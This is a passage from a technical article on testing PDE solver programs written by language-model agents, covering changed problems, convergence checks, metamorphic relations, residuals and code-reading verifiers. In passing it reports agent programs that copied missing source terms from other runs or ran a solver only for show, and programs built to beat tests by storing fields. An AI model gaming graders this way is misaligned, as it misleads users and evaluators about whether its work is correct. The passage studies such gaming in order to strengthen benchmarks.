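An evaluator needs more than one kind of change. Strengthening the source exposed every program that ran a solver for show, while the structural changes missed 24 of 64. Only the structural changes exposed the programs that combined stored fields.

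The result of 34 passes out of 34 is weaker evidence about the agents' programs than it appears. The four passing programs for coupled equations had copied the missing source terms from other runs, as described earlier. On the tasks with flow and a reaction, all 16 programs failed the original version because the grid was too coarse, although they passed every structural change on the finer grid. Excluding the four that copied source terms leaves 30 programs from two families. With no failures among 30, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10%, or more if two programs for the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

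The agents also knew their programs would take the problem as input, and the prompt forbade the exact-solution shortcut. In the earlier experiments, where the agents had less reason to write general code, 28 of the 90 unclear programs depended on some special feature of the original problem.

A changed problem can also be easier than the original. On the L-shaped plates, 14 of 16 programs passed the original task, but all 16 passed with the higher edge value. Raising the edge value by 0.125 raises the whole solution of Poisson's equation by 0.125. The programs' absolute errors stay the same, but the evaluator divides them by a larger reference, which is probably why two more programs passed.

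### Refining the mesh

Changing the mesh and leaving the problem alone tests whether the error shrinks as the method predicts. Consider three invented solvers for the same task, with these relative errors:

| Cells per side | Second-order solver | First-order solver | Stalled solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.0040 | 0.0040 | 0.0022 |
| 64 | 0.0010 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |
| 128 | 0.00025 | 0.0010 | 0.00195 |

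With 64 cells per side, all three solvers pass a limit of 0.0023, the median in *PDEAgent-Bench*. With 32 cells per side, only the stalled solver passes, even though it is the faulty one.

The order of convergence separates them. Between 64 and 128 cells it is

- ln(0.0010 / 0.00025) / ln 2 = 2 for the second-order solver
- ln(0.0020 / 0.0010) / ln 2 = 1 for the first-order solver
- ln(0.0020 / 0.00195) / ln 2 ≈ 0.04 for the stalled solver.

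Someone who later needs an error of 0.00001 would have to use about 640 cells per side with the second-order solver, or 410,000 in total on a square. The first-order solver would need 12,800 per side, or 164 million in total, and the stalled solver would not reach that error with any number of cells.

The stalled solver's error drops by 0.0002 and then by 0.00005, a quarter as much. A second-order method converging to a field about 0.0019 away from the reference would produce this pattern. A conductivity wrong by 0.2% could cause such an offset. Comparing the solver's runs only with each other would show normal second-order convergence, so the test needs a known answer, as it does when a designer checks a reference program.

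The error can stop shrinking even when the program solves the right equation. If the program refines its mesh but keeps the same time step, the error from the time step remains. Stopping an iterative solver too early has a similar effect, as does comparing the output with a numerical reference that is itself off by 0.0019.

The grader can run this test only if it can set the resolution. In *PDEAgent-Bench* the agent chooses the mesh, and asking for output on a finer grid would only sample the same solution at more points. The contract could require a function such as `solve(case_spec, level)`, where each increase in `level` halves the mesh spacing and shortens the time step to match. The agent could still choose the method and the starting mesh. The grader should set a minimum order of convergence rather than an exact one, because some methods converge faster than any fixed power of the spacing.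 The minimum also has to suit the problem, since a sharp corner slows convergence even for a correct solver.

In Linghu and Wang's tasks with flow and a reaction, the output grid did set the resolution. Going from 16 to 31 points per side halves the spacing exactly, and the errors given earlier for the two grids imply a convergence order of about 1.2, close to the method's expected order of 1. There is no sign that these programs solved the wrong equation.

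The same test could help explain why Gemini's convection–diffusion program narrowly failed. Doubling the number of cells per side should cut the error to about an eighth in a sound program with quadratic elements. If the error only halved, a likely cause would be the added stabilisation term. If it barely changed, a likely cause would be the stopping tolerance or the boundary condition.

### Relations between answers

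A metamorphic test compares a program's answers to two related problems, so it doesn't need a reference solution. For the temperature of a plate with constant conductivity, these relations should hold:

- Doubling the heat source doubles the temperature, if the edges stay at zero.
- Raising every edge and starting temperature by 5 degrees raises the whole plate by 5 degrees.
- Mirroring the problem from left to right mirrors the answer.
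- Stopping a simulation halfway and restarting it from the result gives the same final temperatures.

The second relation is similar to the one GPT-6 Astra used in the study by Hamdi and colleagues to expose a faulty program for a rubber-like material.

A program can satisfy relations like these and still be wrong. For example, a program that uses the conductivity of aluminium for a steel plate satisfies all four, and one that always returns zeros passes the doubling and mirroring tests but fails the 5-degree test.

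The choice of relation also affects which faults a test can catch. Suppose a program writes its array with x and y swapped. If the evaluator swaps x and y in the problem, the program's output is transposed, just as a correct program's would be, so the test misses the fault. Mirroring the problem from left to right catches it, provided the problem has no symmetry that hides the flip, because the faulty array flips from top to bottom instead.

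The evaluator has to allow some tolerance in these comparisons, because a program may build a slightly different mesh for the mirrored plate. Too large a tolerance will hide small faults.

### Totals and residuals

A conservation check compares totals, such as the amount of dye in a closed tank, at the start and end of a simulation. According to Song and colleagues, the AutoMOOSE system checks its finished simulations against conservation laws, known limits and scaling relations.

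These checks find leaks, but they don't test whether the dye is in the right place. Suppose dye spreads in a closed tube of length 1 and its concentration is

u = 1 + e^(−π²κt) cos(πx)

The total is 1 for every value of κ, so if a program doubles κ by mistake, the total is still exactly right, but the relative error at κt = 0.05 is about 15%.

The grid limits how precisely the evaluator can measure the total. For sin(πx) sin(πy) on a 100 by 100 grid, the usual trapezoidal sum is off by about 0.017%, so a much smaller leak could go unnoticed. The program could calculate the total more accurately from its own mesh, but then the evaluator would have to rely on the program's figure.

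A residual check puts the returned field back into the equation and measures how far the two sides differ. Du, Sun and Yang (2026), in *AutoNumerics*, use it for problems without an exact solution. Their system has GPT-4.1 agents design, write and debug solvers. If the equation is L(u) = f, the relative residual is

‖L(u) − f‖ / ‖f‖

Each generated solver must calculate and return its own residual, and the system checks that the value is valid. This is convenient because the solver already has its mesh and method. However, if the agent gets a sign wrong in the solver, it may make the same mistake in the residual, which would then be small even though the solver solved the wrong equation.

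If the evaluator calculates the residual itself, it has to estimate derivatives from values on a grid, which introduces errors. For Poisson's equation with the solution sin(πx) sin(πy) on a 100 by 100 grid, the standard finite difference formula gives even the exact solution a relative residual of about 0.00008. A program's solution to the finite difference equations on that grid has a residual of zero, although it is off by about 0.00008.

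For this reason Cai and colleagues don't simply reward small residuals when they train a model to write solvers. Writing ρ for the size of the residual, they measure

|ρ(submission) − ρ(reference)| / ρ(reference)

Comparing a program's residual with the reference's penalises a program whose residual is much larger or much smaller. It also brings back the need for a reference, so in their system the residual supplements the ordinary error measure.

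Residuals also exaggerate rough errors. Shifting the exact solution above by 0.0001, alternately up and down at neighbouring points, gives a relative error of only 0.0002 but a relative residual of about 79%, because second derivatives greatly magnify rapid changes. Adding 5 degrees everywhere, however, leaves the residual of Poisson's equation at zero, so a residual check has to cover the boundary and initial conditions as well.

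### Reading the equation from the code

All these tests check a program's outputs, but software can sometimes identify the equation a program solves directly from its code. Song and colleagues do this for MOOSE, where the user describes a simulation in an input file instead of programming the solver. Each object in the file adds one known term or boundary condition. For example, a `Diffusion` object adds the spreading term, and a `BodyForce` object adds a source.

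The benchmark has 220 requests in ordinary engineering language, each with an expert's input file. The verifier records the terms, coefficients, boundary conditions and initial conditions in a model's file, and whether the problem changes with time. It compares each item with the expert's version and marks it satisfied, violated or unresolved, without running the simulation or using a language model.

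These are the results for files that ran:

| Model | Files that ran, of 220 | Encoded a different problem |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 145 | 59 (41%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 112 | 66 (59%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91 | 55 (60%) |
| GPT-6 Sol | 143 | 97 (68%) |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 133 | 40 (30%) |

The two GPT-6 models first wrote out the problem they intended to encode. The researchers ran the OpenAI models with reasoning switched off, so they might do considerably better in normal use. For the first three models, the most common faults were wrong coefficients (104 of the 180 faulty files that ran) and wrong boundary conditions (83).

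Song and colleagues tested the verifier by altering the experts' files. It accepted all 962 changes that did not affect the physics, such as renaming a variable or splitting one term into two. A simple comparison of objects and parameters would have flagged 742 of these. Of 1,313 changes to the physics, the verifier flagged 1,286 and accepted none of the other 27.

The researchers also ran a sample of the models' files and compared the results with the reference solutions:

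| Verifier's result | Within 1% of the reference | More than 1% off |
|---|---|---|
| Every check satisfied | 42 | 6 |
| At least one violation | 7 | 56 |

An ordinary 1% error limit would have caught most of the faulty files, but seven of the 49 files within the limit (14%) differed from the expert's problem. Some of those differences may be harmless, because the verifier compares files literally and would flag a change of units. The verifier also passed six files whose results were more than 1% off. It doesn't check whether the mesh is fine enough or the solver has converged, so it can't replace a test of the output.

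### When the specification is wrong

When no expert version is available, the verifier has to rely on a specification that a model extracts from the request. If the model misreads the request, the verifier's feedback can repeat the error.

Song and colleagues gave each model one chance to repair its file. In one condition the model received the verifier's report, based on the model's own reading of the request, and in another it checked its own work. They scored each result by the weighted share of checks it satisfied against the expert's version. Files repaired with the report scored 0.024 higher than self-checked files for GPT-6 Sol but 0.037 lower for GPT-5.4. In 28 of the 35 cases where the report made GPT-5.4 mini's file worse, the model had followed the report and introduced new errors.

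The researchers then corrected the specifications in stages for the three models that had done significantly worse with the report. Once they had corrected every error they could, all three did better with the report than with self-checking, by 0.012 to 0.047.

Benchmark designers have an advantage here because they already know the intended equation, but they can also get it wrong. Song and colleagues corrected 38 terms in 34 of their own 220 expert files. In the PDEViBench tasks with a sign error, the structured record was right and the printed formula was wrong, so a verifier that used the record would have marked agents wrong for following the instructions.

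Whether the method extends to other software depends on how the code expresses the equation. DOLFINx and Firedrake programs normally state it term by term in a language called UFL, and Song and colleagues say a similar verifier could work there. A deal.II program usually builds the equation inside loops, which are much harder to interpret automatically. For all three, the verifier would also have to check that the program returns the solution of that equation, since a program could state the right equation and return something else. This is harder to do in a MOOSE input file because MOOSE does the solving.

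### A thin plate solved as a thick block

Deotale, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) reported the plane-stress mistake mentioned at the start in their study of *ALL–FEM*, a system of language-model agents that write finite element programs. One of the study's 39 test problems involves a steel plate 1 metre long and 0.2 metres high. The left edge is fixed, and the right edge moves 1 millimetre to the right. The task is to map the horizontal displacement.

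Llama 3.3 70B wrote the program that used the thick-block model. The plot's match with the reference is unsurprising, because the task fixes the horizontal displacement at both ends, so the displacement rises almost evenly from 0 to 1 millimetre in either model.

A contract that required the force or the vertical displacement could have exposed the error without anyone reading the code. With a Poisson's ratio ν of 0.3, as in the task, the thick-block model makes the plate stiffer by a factor of 1/(1 − ν²), or about 1.10, so the force needed to stretch it would be about 10% too high. Away from the ends, the plate would also narrow 43% too much, because the ratio of narrowing to stretching rises from 0.30 to ν/(1 − ν), or about 0.43.

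Deotale and colleagues had a language model compare the program with the reference code, then checked the reported differences themselves. This way, experts don't have to read all the code, and their check keeps a program from being faulted because of a mistaken report. However, they can still miss differences that the model overlooks, because they check only the ones it reports.

They chose plots instead of a relative L2 limit because the systems used different meshes, and transferring solutions between meshes can add errors. A fixed evaluation grid avoids most of this problem because each program samples its own solution at the grid points.

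### Scoring the choice of method

Some evaluators read code to judge its quality as well as its correctness. Zhang, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc*, ask whether a program uses the PETSc library as an expert would. Their benchmark has six problems and 14 separate evaluators. A program must first compile, run, avoid memory errors and follow basic PETSc rules, or it scores zero. The others then contribute to a score out of 100:

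| Category | Weight | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 35% | Numerical error |
| Library use | 20% | Error handling, readiness for parallel computing |
| Performance | 15% | Runtime |
| Code quality | 15% | Readability, documentation |
| Suitability | 15% | Choice of algorithm and solver |

The accuracy score is e^(−ε/0.001), where ε is the relative error, so it falls smoothly as the error grows instead of dropping suddenly at a threshold. An error of 0.0001 earns 0.90, and an error of 0.001 earns 0.37.

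Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 each attempted every problem three times, without feedback. Of the 54 programs, 25 scored zero because they failed to compile or crashed. The programs that ran were generally readable and used sensible methods, but they followed PETSc's conventions less well. Many used an error-handling command that PETSc deprecated in 2022. An output test would not detect this, but it matters to anyone maintaining the code.

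A program that earned no marks for correctness but typical marks in the other categories would still get a combined score of about 50, so Zhang and colleagues also report each category separately.

Six of the 14 evaluators rely on a language model's judgement. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the judge, then had Claude Opus 4.6 score some of the same programs. On the 12 that ran, the two judges' totals differed by 1.1 points on average and by 4.5 at most. This shows that the scores are fairly stable, but they could still be wrong. The two experts in PDEViBench also agreed on many programs that they had misjudged. Zhang and colleagues say the next step is to compare their judges with PETSc experts.

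Gaonkar and colleagues ask whether the solver should be explicit or implicit, which has a definite answer and so doesn't need a judge. An explicit method calculates the next value directly from the current one. An implicit method solves an equation for the next value, which takes more work per step but allows much longer steps on stiff problems. For y′ = −1000y, the simplest explicit method needs steps shorter than 0.002, so it takes more than 5,000 steps to reach t = 10. The solution is almost zero by t = 0.01, so an implicit method can cover the rest in a few long steps.

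The diagnostic problems mentioned earlier contain large coefficients that are supposed to cancel. On the trigonometric problems, GPT-4.1 chose correctly 21.7% of the time with a basic prompt and 100% of the time when told to simplify first. With reasoning switched on, the small model Qwen3-8B scored 100% on all three problem sets, even with the basic prompt.

The test has a serious weakness, because "explicit" is always the right answer and a model could score 100% by always giving it, without doing any algebra. Mixing in problems that really are stiff would fix this. Two of the three sample identities in the paper are also wrong. The paper gives sin(t + π/2) + cos t as zero, but the sum is 2 cos t, and its algebraic example comes to −4 instead of zero. These may be misprints, but if the same errors are in the dataset, some problems could really be stiff, which would make their "explicit"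 answers wrong.

A runtime limit also reduces the need to grade the choice of solver directly. Choosing an implicit method for a non-stiff problem mostly wastes time, as does choosing an explicit method with automatic step control for a stiff one. If the problem is large enough, the limit will catch either mistake.

### Where the extra effort is worth it

Running a program again takes much less time than having an expert read it. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 349 DOLFINx tasks in *PDEAgent-Bench*. Running each of those programs on three changed problems would take less than nine hours on one server, even at 30 seconds a run. An expert would need 58 hours to read them at ten minutes each. New references are easy to produce for manufactured tasks, since the designer only has to choose another formula.

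A convergence test takes more computing time. If runtime is proportional to the number of cells, two extra runs of a 2D solve, at half and twice the resolution, together take 4.25 times as long as the original run. In 3D they take just over eight times as long. Time-dependent problems take longer still if the program also shortens its time step on the finer grid. An evaluator could estimate how many of the passing programs converge properly by testing a random sample of them.

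Conservation and metamorphic tests are most useful when there is no good reference. With an accurate reference, an ordinary error check catches most of the same faults, except small conservation errors that grow over time.

A verifier like the one for MOOSE is easy to run but takes a lot of work to build, because someone has to determine what each type of object adds to the equation. The MOOSE version covers 130 types of term. That effort makes sense for a widely used framework whose files contain the equation in explicit form. For other code, a language model can flag suspicious passages for a person to check, but its judgment alone is a weak reason to fail a program that has passed every numerical test. Rerunning the program on a problem chosen to expose the suspected fault gives better evidence.

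An evaluator should first try any added test on programs with known faults. Hamdi and colleagues judge model-written tests this way. The constructed programs in PDEViBench show why this matters. Changing the source and the edge value would have seemed a thorough test if nobody had tried to beat it with a program that stores two fields.
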